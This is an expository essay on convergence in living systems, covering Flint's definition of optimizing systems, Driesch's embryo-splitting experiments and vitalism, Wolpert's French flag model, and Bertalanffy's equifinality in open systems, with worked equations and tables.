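# Homeostasis, Canalization and Equifinality: Organisms as Optimizing Systems

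## What an optimizing system is and why organisms are the model case

Organisms tend to reach certain characteristic states and to return to them after injury or disturbance. For example, a felled tree can sprout from its stump. Vandals cut down the Sycamore Gap tree beside Hadrian's Wall in northern England in September 2023 (Kuta 2026, *England's Beloved Sycamore Gap Tree Is Showing Signs of Life*). Three years later, the stump had new shoots up to three feet tall (Hardaker 2026, *Sycamore Gap tree begins to regrow*). Such shoots grow from dormant buds in the bark, or from pads of young tissue that living wood cells form after an injury. They draw on the old tree's roots and stored energy, as the magazine Northern Woodlands explains.

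Biologists have studied behaviour of this kind under several names, including homeostasis, canalization and equifinality, and philosophers have argued over whether it amounts to having a goal. Since 2020 it has also interested some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They wanted a definition of optimization that would cover physical processes as well as computer programs. One of them, Alex Flint, defined optimization in terms of convergence and used a growing tree as a leading example.

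### Flint's definition

The word "optimization" has at least two uses. To a computer scientist, an optimization algorithm is a program that looks for the input at which a function takes its lowest or highest value. To an engineer, optimizing a nail factory means getting more nails out of it for the same cost. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) examines what these uses share with other cases, such as a team of people building a house, and proposes that each involves an optimizing system. This is a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

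A configuration is a complete state of the system, which for a physical system means the arrangement of all its atoms. The configuration space is the set of all possible configurations. The target set contains the configurations the system tends toward, and the basin of attraction contains all the starting configurations from which it reaches the target set. A perturbation is a change made to the system from outside while it is running. In the house example, the system is a closed site with builders, food, materials and a blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it back. But if someone scrambles the site so thoroughly that no builders are left, the system is outside its basin of attraction, so no house gets built.

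Many systems fail the test. Rolling billiard balls eventually stop, but if a player moves one of them, they stop in different places. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but water molecules outside have no tendency to go back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier judged optimization by how highly an agent ranks the final state and how unlikely that state was to arise by itself. Under Flint's definition, one can test whether a system optimizes by disturbing it and watching what happens, which requires neither an agent nor a ranking.

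### A program that ignores interference

Flint's simplest worked example is a program that computes the square root of two. It minimizes the function (x² − 2)², which reaches its lowest value, zero, when x² equals 2. At each step, the program computes the slope at its current estimate of x, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of that slope from the estimate. At a first estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero, when the estimate is about 1.41421356.

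Suppose someone interrupts the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with 5. The slope at 5 is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and after many more steps the program returns to the same answer. Most programs, by contrast, crash or give wrong output if someone overwrites a variable they are using.

For this program, we can treat the estimate's possible values as the configuration space, the square root of two as the target, and the overwriting as the perturbation. Strictly, Flint wants the configurations to be physical states of the whole computer, because otherwise the analysis would leave out the machine and cover only the number it is working on.

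Flint also writes that the first estimate can be any number, which is too strong. Negative estimates close to zero settle at minus the square root of two, where the function is just as low. An estimate of exactly zero stays there because the slope is zero. If the first estimate is beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. The program therefore converges only from a limited basin, which fits Flint's general view that every basin has an outer rim and a system pushed past it "dies".

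Mathematicians already had most of this vocabulary. In dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under fixed rules, an attractor is a state or set of states that nearby states approach. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors*, an entry in an online reference work on systems theory, compares basins of attraction to the areas that rivers drain: where the rain falls decides which lake it ends up in. The square-root program has two lakes, one at each root, and zero lies on the watershed between them. An attractor can also be a loop. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into the same swing from different starting positions, and a loop of this kind is a limit cycle. (Flint's own example of a limit cycle is a satellite in orbit. This looks like a slip, given that the satellite does not return to its orbit after a nudge.)

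Flint uses "attractor" and "target set" interchangeably. The two are close, but mathematicians have defined "attractor" in different ways. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, found no agreement on the most useful definition, compared several, and proposed a permissive one. Under Milnor's definition, a randomly chosen starting point must have some chance of ending up in the attractor, and no part of the attractor may be superfluous. For example, if a point moves around a circle in equal steps, each an irrational fraction of a full turn, it comes close to every place on the circle over time. The whole circle therefore counts as an attractor, even though it attracts nothing from outside. This system would not count as an optimizing system, because Flint requires the basin to be larger than the target set.

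### The tree in the box

To analyse a tree, Flint imagines a sealed cube, 100 metres on a side, containing fertile soil, suitable air and a single tree. The configurations are all possible arrangements of the atoms in the cube. The vast majority are a uniform haze of gas. A tiny fraction contain soil, and a far smaller fraction contain a living tree.

The target set consists of the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as it can, given its soil, its air and the physical difficulty of moving sugars up and down a tall trunk. There are many of these, since branches can fork and leaves can sprout in countless patterns, but they are a tiny share of all the arrangements. The basin consists of every arrangement that includes a viable tree at any stage of growth, starting with a seed in the ground.

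Moving some soil, stripping some leaves or sawing off a branch may change the tree's final shape, but it does not stop the tree from growing to full size. Flint goes further and says that a whole new tree would grow even if the trunk were cut at its base. The regrowth at Sycamore Gap only partly supports this, because three-foot shoots are far from a full-grown tree, and the National Trust, the charity that manages the site, helped them by reducing soil compaction around the roots and limiting human disturbance. Regrowth also depends on the species. Most conifers cannot sprout from a stump, according to Northern Woodlands, although redwoods do it very well, so felling takes a typical conifer outside its basin of attraction.

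Without a supply of energy, the tree in the sealed box would eventually die and everything in the box would decay into a uniform mixture. To deal with this, Flint suggests either assuming a power source outside the box or asking only what the system tends toward within a limited time.

Flint argues that no single part of the box does the optimizing. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it is not an object in the box and does not drive the growth of this particular tree. The tree's DNA looks like a better candidate, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can be disabling. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also needs the cell's machinery to make proteins, and the cell needs the rest of the tree to collect energy, water and nutrients.

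Flint responds similarly to a puzzle from Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, who asked whether a person's liver optimizes that person's income, since the person could earn little without it. Flint agrees that the liver is necessary, but compares asking whether it is the part that optimizes to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Flint does not discuss the division between the tree as a whole and the soil and air that it turns into more tree. This division is reasonable, but it differs from the one between a robot and a ball it carries, because the tree is also the thing under construction, and the target set describes the tree itself.

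### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three measures for comparing optimizing systems. Robustness is the variety and size of the perturbations a system can absorb and still reach the same target set. Duality is how far the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Retargetability is whether a very small physical change can give the system a new target set that it reaches as reliably as the old one.

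| | Ball in a valley | Tree | Robot moving a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rolls back after a push, but a barrier stops it | Regrows leaves, branches and, in some species, the trunk | Carries the ball over barriers, but minor damage to the robot can end the process |
| Duality | Low: nothing in the valley plays the robot's part | Low: no separate part does the optimizing | High: the robot acts and the ball moves |
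| Retargetability | Low: a new resting place needs a new valley | Intermediate: a new leaf shape needs the same genetic change in every cell | High: a few altered memory cells give a new destination |

The ball already counts as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Flint sees a continuous range from the ball to the robot, with no point at which optimization begins. Adding the robot to the valley lets the system move the ball past obstacles that would stop it under gravity alone, but it also adds new ways to fail, since one flipped bit in the wrong memory cell can leave the robot inert. Another small change could reverse the robot's goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Flint suggests that how easily the robot can be given a new goal is related to what people mean by an agent.

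The definition is interesting because it includes trees. In 2020 Flint knew of no machine that could gather resources as flexibly as a tree or recover from comparable dismemberment. Yet a definition based on robots would probably exclude trees, because it would treat optimization as something that a mind with a goal does to the world around it. Organisms are the model case because they converge so strongly while having, on Flint's account, so little division between optimizer and optimized.

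### What converges in a living thing

In homeostasis, an organism actively keeps internal variables, such as body temperature, within narrow limits. Only a small number of quantities converge, while much else in the body keeps changing. A healthy body is close to its target most of the time, so the convergence shows mainly after a disturbance, as when a runner's temperature rises during a race and comes down afterward. This recovery also distinguishes homeostasis from the bottle cap, which can't return water to the bottle once it has spilled.

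Canalization is the tendency of development to give the same outcome despite genetic or environmental variation. The British embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term, and Waddington (1956) described normal development as following distinct paths, so that a mass of tissue becomes a leg or a wing and is hard to turn into anything in between. After a mild disturbance, development still tends to reach its normal result. An embryo that falls behind rejoins the sequence further along, rather than returning to its earlier state as a runner's temperature does. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Canalization* links this to "homeorhesis", the return to a course of change rather than to a fixed value. To describe this in Flint's terms, we have to let the target set change over time or consider only the end of development.

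Equifinality is reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. A sycamore grown from a seed and one grown from a stump go through different stages, but both can become full-grown trees. Of the three biological ideas, equifinality is the closest to Flint's definition. It does not require canalization, since two trees can both reach full size even if their branches grow quite differently.

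A ball in a valley also reaches one end state from many starting points, yet it seems very different from an embryo. Flint treats this difference as one of degree. Others think convergence alone is too broad a criterion for optimization, and they have proposed several further requirements: a controller that measures a deviation and acts to reduce it, a program such as the one biologists find in the genome, a history of natural selection for the outcome, or a self that the process maintains.

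## Driesch's split embryos and the argument for a non-mechanical cause

The German embryologist Hans Driesch concluded in the 1890s that the cause of convergence is not physical, after finding that a sea urchin embryo could lose half its cells and still become a complete larva. Other biologists repeated the experiments and accepted the results. Few accepted Driesch's explanation, but embryologists took decades to develop a good physical alternative.

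### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

Driesch set out to repeat an experiment by Wilhelm Roux, another German embryologist. Roux thought that the nucleus of a fertilized egg held a separate unit for each heritable character, and that cell division distributed these units so that each cell received only those it needed to make its own part of the body. On this view, an embryo is a mosaic of parts that develop independently.

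To test this, Roux tried to kill one cell in two-celled frog embryos. According to Kearl, in *Contributions to the Development of the Embryo*, an encyclopedia entry on Roux's 1888 paper, eggs treated with a cold needle either did not develop or developed normally. A heated needle destroyed most of the eggs, but in a small percentage one cell survived and formed half an embryo. Jenkinson (1909), in *Experimental Embryology*, describes these embryos as having half of the tube that becomes the spinal cord and half a gut, open on the side of the dead cell. Only the notochord, a supporting rod along the back, was whole.

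Driesch used sea urchin eggs, which survive rough handling, and separated the two cells instead of killing one. In his original report, *Entwicklungsmechanische Studien* (1891), he describes putting 50 to 100 eggs in a glass vial four centimetres long and shaking it with all his strength for five minutes or more. At best, this gave him about ten separated cells, and roughly half of all the cells he separated were dead.

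At first, the surviving isolated cells mostly developed as Roux would have predicted. When an intact embryo had sixteen cells, an isolated cell had produced eight, arranged like half of the normal sixteen. By evening, these cells had formed an open hemisphere. The next morning, Driesch found complete hollow balls of cells, half the normal size, swimming around.

Of about 50 viable cells, 30 reached this hollow-ball stage, the blastula. Fifteen became gastrulae, in which the gut has started to form, and three became plutei, the sea urchin's larvae. None of the survivors turned into half a larva. Kearl writes in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* that each cell became a complete larva, which is more than Driesch reported. Driesch blamed the losses on the shaking and the small dishes. This is plausible, because at least half of the control embryos, which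 he had shaken without separating their cells, also stopped developing early.

In another 41 eggs, the shaking stretched the outer membrane and loosened the two cells without freeing them. Six of these eggs split into separate twins, and one became a pair of joined larvae. Driesch had seen no such splitting among the thousands of other larvae he was studying at the time.

In Flint's terms, shaking the cells apart is a perturbation and the larva is the target. The target set must include larvae of different sizes, because these embryos developed the normal form and proportions but not the normal size.

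Roux replied that the early half-embryos supported the mosaic theory, according to Bolduc (2023) in *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism*. He attributed their later recovery to a reserve copy of the hereditary material, which he thought the cell used only after an injury. He had already proposed such a reserve to explain why some of his half-frogs later grew their missing halves.

### Flattened eggs and regrown heads

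Driesch next changed the positions of the nuclei without removing anything. *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), his published Aberdeen lectures, describes how he pressed sea urchin eggs between two glass plates. Under pressure, the cells could divide only sideways, so at the eight-cell stage they lay in one flat sheet instead of the normal two rings of four. When he released the pressure, the next division produced two sheets of eight.

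Many nuclei now had the wrong neighbours. If each had carried the instructions for one part of the body, the larvae should have been jumbled, but they were normal. The embryologist Oscar Hertwig got the same result with frog eggs. The one way Jenkinson saw to save Roux's theory was to suppose that pressure changed the order of the divisions but not which part each nucleus ended up in. He thought people would say this only to defend a theory they already held.

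Some adult animals can do something similar. *Tubularia* is a small marine polyp with a flower-like head on a stem. If someone cuts off the head, a stretch of the remaining stem turns into a new one, wherever the cut falls. The new head does not bud from the wound. Two rings of tentacles form inside the stem, and in short pieces of stem they are smaller. (The size does not shrink strictly in proportion, and Driesch admitted in a footnote that he had assumed it did to keep the theory simple.)

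The sea squirt *Clavellina* impressed Driesch even more. He cut off its branchial apparatus, the basket-like structure it uses for breathing and feeding. Sometimes this piece lost nearly all its structure, shrank to a small white sphere, rested, and then reorganized into a small but complete sea squirt. If he cut the branchial apparatus in two, in any direction, each surviving piece could do the same.

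### The argument for entelechy

Driesch called all these cases harmonious-equipotential systems. In an equipotential system, every part can form any of the system's structures. It is harmonious if the structures its parts actually form fit together in the right proportions.

He distinguished a part's prospective potency, meaning everything it could become, from its prospective value, meaning what it does become in a particular case. For any part X, he wrote:

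prospective value of X = f(s, l, E)

Here s is the size of the system and l is the position of X within it. E stands for whatever stays the same in every case and makes the result a normally proportioned animal. According to the formula, the same cell may become something else if we change the size of the piece or where we cut it.

The argument then tries to establish what E is. It can be set out in five steps:

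1. Every part of the system can form any of its structures.
2. What a part does form depends on its place in the whole and on the size of the whole.
3. If physics and chemistry explain this, the system must contain a machine, by which Driesch meant a specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a specific result.
4. A piece cut from almost anywhere can produce the whole, so every such piece would need a complete machine. The pieces overlap, so each bit of tissue would have to serve as a different component in a vast number of machines at once. No machine can be cut anywhere, or have its parts rearranged at will, and remain a whole machine.
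5. Something that is not a machine must therefore direct development.

Driesch named this factor entelechy, borrowing Aristotle's word for something that has its end within itself. He held that entelechy had no location, was not a form of energy, and guided development by holding back some of the chemical reactions that could otherwise take place.

In his 1891 paper, Driesch still expected even surprising results to fit into a mechanistic picture of nature, and in 1894 he published a detailed mechanistic theory in which cells influence one another through chemical and mechanical stimuli. Bolduc shows that Driesch gave up this theory because of further experiments, especially ones in which he cut gastrulae in two and each piece re-formed a gut with the normal proportions. He could not see how the stimuli would get to their new places. He then turned to vitalism, the belief that life depends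 on something beyond physics and chemistry, to explain the results.

Entelechy would give the embryo a much higher degree of duality, in Flint's sense, than a tree has, because an immaterial part would optimize a material one. The biochemist Joseph Needham objected that nobody could locate or measure the immaterial part, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that it led to no new laws. Driesch compared entelechy to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. Muller (1996), in *From the Aristotelian soul to genetic and epigenetic information*, objects that a demon would have to use energy to measure the molecules' speeds.

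These objections are reasons to doubt entelechy as a theory, but they do not show which step of the argument is wrong. Driesch inferred entelechy by ruling out the alternatives he could think of, so his argument holds only if his list of possible machines was complete.

### Can a machine survive being cut anywhere?

Step 4 treats a machine as being like a clock, in which each component has one job and one place. Muller points out that biologists can now easily answer part of this, because every cell contains all the genetic information. A piece of an embryo can therefore contain complete instructions wherever someone cuts it.

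The DNA that all cells share explains how any part can form any structure, but DNA alone does not explain how a part comes to form the right one. Something must make cells with the same instructions follow different sections of them. Driesch's second step describes this problem.

The American zoologist Charles Child proposed an answer in 1915. Child thought that an active region of an embryo raises the metabolic rate of the tissue around it, and that the effect fades with distance. Metabolism turned out to explain less than Child hoped, but the British biologist Lewis Wolpert took up the idea of a gradient in 1969 as part of a theory of positional information.

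In Wolpert's theory of development, each cell first acquires a positional value, which reflects its distance from one or more reference points. For example, a chemical might be concentrated at one end of the embryo and scarce at the other, so the amount around a cell depends on its position. The cell then responds to that value by turning into one type of tissue or another. Wolpert explained the theory with a row of cells that has to form a French flag, with equal stripes of blue, white and red, however many cells the row contains.

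### A flag at full and half length

Suppose the row has 90 cells. Cells at the left end release a chemical and keep its concentration there at 90 units. Cells at the right end destroy it and keep the concentration there at zero. In between, the chemical spreads until its concentration falls by one unit per cell. Every cell turns blue if its concentration is above 60 units, white between 60 and 30, and red below 30. The result is three stripes of 30 cells each.

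If the row is cut in half and the concentrations stay as they were, each half makes only its own part of the flag, much as Roux's surviving cell made half a frog. But if the cells at the cut edge take over the role of the missing end, the concentration falls from 90 to zero over 45 cells, by two units per cell, and the stripes are 15 cells wide.

| | Blue cells | White cells | Red cells |
|---|---|---|---|
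| Whole row | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Left half, gradient unchanged | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Right half, gradient unchanged | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Either half, both ends restored | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the whole row, a cell 20 places from the left end turns blue because the concentration around it is 70 units. In the restored left half, the concentration around the same cell is 50 units, so it turns white. The cell's instructions have not changed, and nothing outside the row has directed it.

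This physical system fits Driesch's formula. The length of the row is s, the cell's position is l, and E is the colour rule together with the ability to restore a missing end. Every cell can carry E because E is a set of responses, not a structure spread across the row. Step 4 fails because machines of this kind can rebuild their overall arrangement after a cut, using rules that each part already has.

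Driesch did consider gradients in a footnote to the lectures, where he imagined a stimulus spreading inward from the two cut ends of a *Tubularia* stem and weakening on the way. He objected that differences of intensity could hardly produce distinct structures, and that stimuli from two fixed places would make the ends at their normal size and leave out the middle.

The first objection is weak, since a threshold turns a smooth difference into a sharp one. Driesch had used thresholds himself in the 1894 theory. The second objection is correct for a gradient that does not adjust to the length of the piece, as the second and third rows of the table show. It does not apply if the two ends jointly set the slope, but Driesch had assumed that they would act independently.

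Driesch even described a chemical system that would keep its proportions. A compound breaks down into two products in fixed amounts, and these move to opposite poles, leaving the remainder in the middle. If someone removes part of the system, all three quantities fall by the same fraction, so the three zones stay in proportion. Driesch accepted that this could work in very simple cases but rejected it as a general explanation because an animal has far more parts than materials. The bones of a foot, for instance, are made of the same substance but have different shapes. Wolpert's theory avoids this difficulty because cells at two places can turn into the same tissue and still have different positional values.

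Later experiments found physical causes of the kind the theory requires. In the 1920s Hilde Mangold, working with the German embryologist Hans Spemann, took tissue from the upper lip of the opening through which cells move inward in a newt gastrula. She transplanted it to a different part of another gastrula, where it caused the surrounding cells to help build a second embryo. In the 1980s Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and colleagues demonstrated a gradient of the protein Bicoid in fruit fly embryos. The embryo makes Bicoid from RNA supplied by the mother, and the protein controls sets of other genes. Muller treats this as the final confirmation that gradients exist in embryos. The Bicoid gradient does not by itself show that half an embryo can restore a gradient to its full range, which must happen for the flag pattern to survive a cut.

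### Where the convergence stops

Driesch's wording sometimes suggests that any piece of a harmonious-equipotential system will make a whole. In a caption in his lectures, he says that the machine would have to be present in pieces of every imaginable size, but in the main text he says only that it would have to be present in pieces above certain size limits.

The direction of the cut also matters. When Driesch cut a sea urchin blastula along the axis from its upper, "animal" pole to its lower, "vegetal" pole, both halves could form complete larvae. When he cut it across that axis, near the equator, the animal half usually stopped at the blastula stage. Once the material for the gut is distinct, only the half that contains it can form a complete larva, and the other half makes just the outer-layer organs.

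These failures are easier to explain physically than by entelechy. A cut along the axis leaves each half with part of both ends, while a cut across it leaves each half with only one. The flag fails in the same way if the cells at the cut edge cannot replace what is missing. If Driesch replied that entelechy needs suitable material, the material would explain the difference between the two cuts, and entelechy would add nothing to the explanation.

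Roux's half-frogs had a special cause too. In 1910 the American biologist Jesse McClendon removed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo, and the remaining cell could form a whole embryo. The dead cell that Roux left in place had therefore helped to produce the half. But other conditions mattered as well, because Thomas Hunt Morgan had already obtained whole embryos with the dead cell still attached. Jenkinson reports that the living cell made half an embryo if the egg's dark pole stayed on top, and a whole one of half size if the egg turned over. Driesch thought that turning the egg allowed its contents to rearrange themselves. In sea urchins, a living cell forms a whole larva without such turning, even with a disabled neighbour attached.

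In other animals, early cells recover much less. Isolated cells of comb jellies, marine animals that resemble jellyfish, form partial larvae. An undivided comb jelly egg also forms a partial larva if an experimenter cuts material from one side, even though the nucleus is intact. Henry Crampton removed a lobe containing no nucleus from the eggs of a marine mollusc, and the resulting larvae lacked one type of tissue. Roux was therefore partly right that regions of an egg can have fixed fates, but wrong to attribute this to unequal division of the nucleus.

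When an embryo loses one of its two cells, the result varies with the species and even with the position of the egg. An embryo's basin of attraction therefore can't be described only by how much of the embryo can be removed.

### What Driesch got right

Driesch saw that a cell's fate can depend on its position in the whole, and that an explanation of development must account for this in pieces of different sizes. Muller credits him as the first to recognize the principle explicitly. Spemann adopted the harmonious-equipotential system as a guiding problem, and Wolpert regarded Driesch as a forerunner. Bolduc concludes that the problem was useful to embryology even though entelechy was not.

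Driesch also rejected mechanism for a more general reason. He came to believe that a natural system can never become more varied in structure by itself, so an embryo that grows more complex must get its order from something else. The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy answered this more general argument for vitalism by treating organisms as open systems that exchange matter and energy with their surroundings.

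## Bertalanffy's equifinality in open systems

An open system exchanges matter with its surroundings. In a 1950 paper in *Science*, which the wiki page My Strategy's *System* excerpts at length, Bertalanffy observed that physicists and chemists had studied closed systems almost exclusively, which no material enters or leaves. Reactions in a sealed vessel run until they reach equilibrium, but a living cell never reaches it. The cell keeps taking in material and replacing its components, yet its overall composition stays roughly constant. Bertalanffy called this a steady state.

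The distinction answers Driesch's worry that an embryo could not grow more complex by itself. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, a measure of disorder, cannot fall in a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. For an open system, Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, follows the chemist Ilya Prigogine and splits the change in entropy into two parts:

dS = dₑS + dᵢS

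Processes inside the system produce entropy, dᵢS, which is never negative. The other part, dₑS, crosses the boundary with the material and can be negative. An animal that eats complex molecules and excretes simpler ones can therefore become more ordered while its surroundings become less ordered. This means an embryo can grow more complex without violating the laws of physics, but it does not explain how the embryo does so.

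Bertalanffy also had an explanation for Driesch's experiments, in which half a sea urchin embryo, or two eggs fused together, could produce a normal animal. He described such cases as equifinality and argued that every open system shows it when it reaches a steady state. According to Drack (2015), in *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution*, Bertalanffy thought that Driesch had made the most consistent case against mechanism and had asked the important questions, but had answered them with metaphysics.

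### The simplest open system

Suppose a vessel receives E units of a substance per hour and loses it at a rate proportional to the amount inside. If x is the amount and k is the loss rate, then

dx/dt = E − kx

The amount stops changing when the loss equals the inflow, which happens at x = E/k. For a starting amount x₀, the full solution is

x(t) = E/k + (x₀ − E/k)e^(−kt)

The starting amount appears only in the second term, which shrinks toward zero. With an inflow of 20 units per hour and a loss rate of 0.5 per hour, the vessel settles at 40 units whether it starts empty or overfull:

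| Hours | Starting from 0 | Starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 62.1 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 48.1 |
| 10 | 39.7 | 40.4 |

A sink with a running tap and an open drain behaves similarly. LibreTexts' *Equilibrium & The Steady State Condition* explains that deeper water drains faster, so the level rises until the outflow matches the inflow.

In the first equation, the rate of change depends only on the current amount. The solution contains the final value E/k, so the future can seem to control the present, but Bertalanffy replied that the solution only restates that equation. He reserved the term "true purposiveness" for behaviour guided by foresight of a goal, and saw no reason to attribute such foresight to embryos.

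A sealed vessel holds a substance A that can turn into B and back again. If a given amount of A converts twice as fast as the same amount of B, the reaction balances when there is twice as much B as A. Thirty units of A end up as 10 of A and 20 of B, while 90 units end up as 30 and 60. The final amounts depend on how much A went in, because no material can leave.

### Growing to a fixed size

Bertalanffy used the same reasoning to explain why animals of one species grow to a similar adult size. He assumed that an animal builds tissue in proportion to a surface, such as the lining of the gut, and breaks tissue down in proportion to its weight, W. If its shape stays the same, its surface increases as the two-thirds power of its weight, so

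dW/dt = aW^(2/3) − bW

Here a sets the rate of building and b the rate of breakdown. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at W = (a/b)³. If L is the cube root of the weight, which is proportional to the animal's length, the equation becomes dL/dt = a/3 − (b/3)L. This equation has the same form as the vessel's, with a constant inflow and a proportional loss, so L settles at a/b.

For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.05, with weight in grams and time in days, the final weight is 6³, or 216 grams. At 125 grams the animal builds 7.5 grams of tissue a day and loses 6.25, so it grows. At 343 grams it builds 14.7 and loses 17.15, so it shrinks. Any starting weight above zero leads to the same final weight.

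As evidence, Bertalanffy reproduced a graph of rats whose growth had stopped at day 50 because of a vitamin deficiency. After returning to a normal diet, they reached the normal final weight. The graph does not give the number of rats or how much they varied, so it shows that such a recovery can happen but not how reliably.

The graph does not fully test the equation's prediction. A rat held at 125 grams should resume growing at 1.25 grams a day, as it would have at that weight without the interruption, and then follow the normal curve with a delay. It should grow faster than well-fed rats of its own age, which have almost stopped growing, but no faster than a younger rat of its own weight.

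Catch-up growth is unusually fast growth after a setback. Children often show it after illness or malnutrition, but they do not always reach the height they would otherwise have had, particularly if the malnutrition came early in life or lasted for years. The equation can account for this only if the malnutrition changed a or b, so that the child converges on a smaller final size.

Bertalanffy knew that a formula with three adjustable constants will fit almost any growth curve, so he wanted to check the constants independently. In 1938 he calculated from growth curves that a rat breaks down about 4.5 percent of its tissue a day. Measurements of excreted nitrogen at the time implied less than 0.3 percent. In 1949, researchers using isotope tracers found that rats replace about 4 percent of their protein a day. This agreement is much better evidence than a good fit, because it suggests that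 the constant b measures a real process. However, Bertalanffy's conclusions covered a wider range of species than his data did. A critic, Hemmingsen, complained in 1960 that Bertalanffy kept publishing the same few examples, and Bertalanffy agreed that the theory needed many more.

### Closed systems that converge and open systems that don't

In his less technical chapters, Bertalanffy writes that changing the starting conditions of a closed system always changes its final state. The reaction between A and B is a counterexample. It ends with 10 units of A and 20 of B whether it starts with 30 of A, 30 of B, or 15 of each.

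His formal theorem is more careful. In a closed system some quantity, such as total mass, stays constant. If two starting states differ in that quantity, their final states must differ too, so a closed system cannot be equifinal with regard to all its components. This is correct, but it allows a good deal of convergence. Starting states with equal totals can reach the same final state, and those with unequal totals can still converge in some of their components. For example, suppose we stir different amounts of salt into equal jars of water, seal them, and keep them at the same temperature. In all the jars with undissolved salt at the bottom, the water ends up equally salty, and only the amount of undissolved salt differs.

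Open systems can also have conserved quantities. *The History and Status of General Systems Theory* (Bertalanffy, 1972) describes closed systems as open ones with added constraints, such as conservation of mass. But a system can be open to some substances and closed to others. Imagine a cell that takes in food and expels waste but neither makes nor loses enzymes, the proteins that speed up its reactions. If it starts with twice as much enzyme, it may settle into a different steady state and stay there.

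Openness does not guarantee convergence either. If the drain in the sink is replaced with a pump that removes a fixed amount of water per minute, the sink overflows when the pump is slower than the tap and empties when it is faster. If the two rates are exactly equal, the water stays at whatever level it started from. Water still flows through the sink, but the level no longer tends to return after a disturbance.

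Bertalanffy recognized part of this problem. He noted that the equations for an open system can also lead to unlimited growth or endless oscillation, and one of his own growth types has no steady state. In some insect larvae, metabolism and growth both increase in proportion to weight. A larva that starts twice as heavy as another stays twice as heavy until metamorphosis ends its growth.

He therefore limited his claim to open systems that do reach a steady state. His proof covers only simple equations of the kind above, but he often stated the result without that restriction. The unrestricted claim is false because an open system can have several steady states. Suppose a cell makes a protein that stimulates its own production. When x units are present, the cell makes 5x²/(x² + 4) units per hour and loses x units per hour. Production and loss balance at 0, 1 and 4 units. If the cell starts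 with half a unit, the protein disappears, but if it starts with two, the amount rises to four. One unit separates the starting amounts that lead to these two outcomes, as zero did for Flint's square-root program.

Convergence in all these examples depends on stability, meaning that if the system moves away from a state in either direction, the resulting changes bring it back. The amount in the first vessel returns to 40 because the loss rises above the inflow when there is more than 40 and falls below it when there is less. Openness, by contrast, supplies the energy and material that let a system be stable somewhere other than at chemical equilibrium, which for an organism means death. *Genealogies of organizational closure*, a history of ideas about how living things maintain themselves, similarly distinguishes thermodynamic equilibrium from the wider idea of an attractor. It also repeats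 the criticism that Driesch mistook the physics of closed systems for physics as a whole.

Bertalanffy's definition of a closed system helps with a difficulty in Flint's account. Flint wants an optimizing system to be physically closed, yet he allows the tree's sealed box an outside power source. By Bertalanffy's definition, a box that lets in light but no matter is still closed. The tree inside it is open, since it exchanges water and gases with the soil and air around it.

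The theorem about conserved quantities still applies to the box, so if two boxes contain different amounts of carbon, their atoms can't end up in the same arrangement. This is consistent with Flint's definition, because his target set includes every arrangement in which the box contains a full-grown tree. Whether a system converges therefore depends partly on where we draw its boundary and which of its features we count.

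### From amounts to embryos

The equation for the vessel assumes that its contents are thoroughly mixed, but an embryo's are not. Driesch's problem was to explain how half an embryo gets its parts into the right places at the right relative sizes.

Bertalanffy came closest to addressing this problem with a model of three substances in a cell. The cell absorbs sugar at a rate proportional to the difference between the concentrations outside and inside. Some of the sugar turns reversibly into starch, and some breaks down into waste, which leaves the cell. With suitable rates and an outside concentration of 20, the cell settles at 10 units of sugar, 30 of starch and 5 of waste. If the outside concentration doubles, all three amounts double, so their proportions stay the same.

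This resembles a half-sized larva with normal proportions. But Driesch objected to his own chemical example because an animal has many more parts than materials, and the same objection applies to Bertalanffy's model. An explanation has to include position, as Wolpert's gradients do. Open systems can produce gradients spontaneously, and *Genealogies of organizational closure* credits an early model with showing this before Alan Turing published his chemical theory of how embryos form patterns. Bertalanffy offered equifinality only as an "explanation in principle" and admitted that nobody could specify the processes that lead from an egg to an animal.

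Bertalanffy suggested that embryos lose the ability to recover because their parts become more independent during development. At first, he thought, every part interacts with every other, but eventually the remaining parts can no longer make up for the loss of one. This explanation fits the sea urchin embryos that could not form a complete larva without the material for the gut, but it does not predict when the ability will disappear or in which species.

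Bertalanffy thought that regulation by feedback mostly comes later in development, because it needs structures that the embryo has yet to build. Drack and Betz (2017), in *The basis of theory building in biology lies in the organism concept*, note that an early embryo, for example, has no blood sugar level to keep constant.

### A steady state need not be a good one

The three-substance model also shows how an open system responds to a lasting disturbance. Suppose the cell starts to break down sugar three times as fast. Its sugar falls from 10 units to 5, which widens the difference from the outside and raises its intake from 10 units per hour to 15. The sugar stays at 5 unless the breakdown rate returns to normal, in which case it returns to 10. Bertalanffy called this adaptation, but the equations would be the same even if 5 units were too little to keep the cell alive.

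A candle flame also has a steady state. It takes in wax and oxygen, gives off heat and gases, and recovers its size after a light puff of air. A stronger puff takes it outside its basin of attraction and puts it out. If reaching a steady state from many starting points were enough to make an organism goal-directed, the flame would be goal-directed too.

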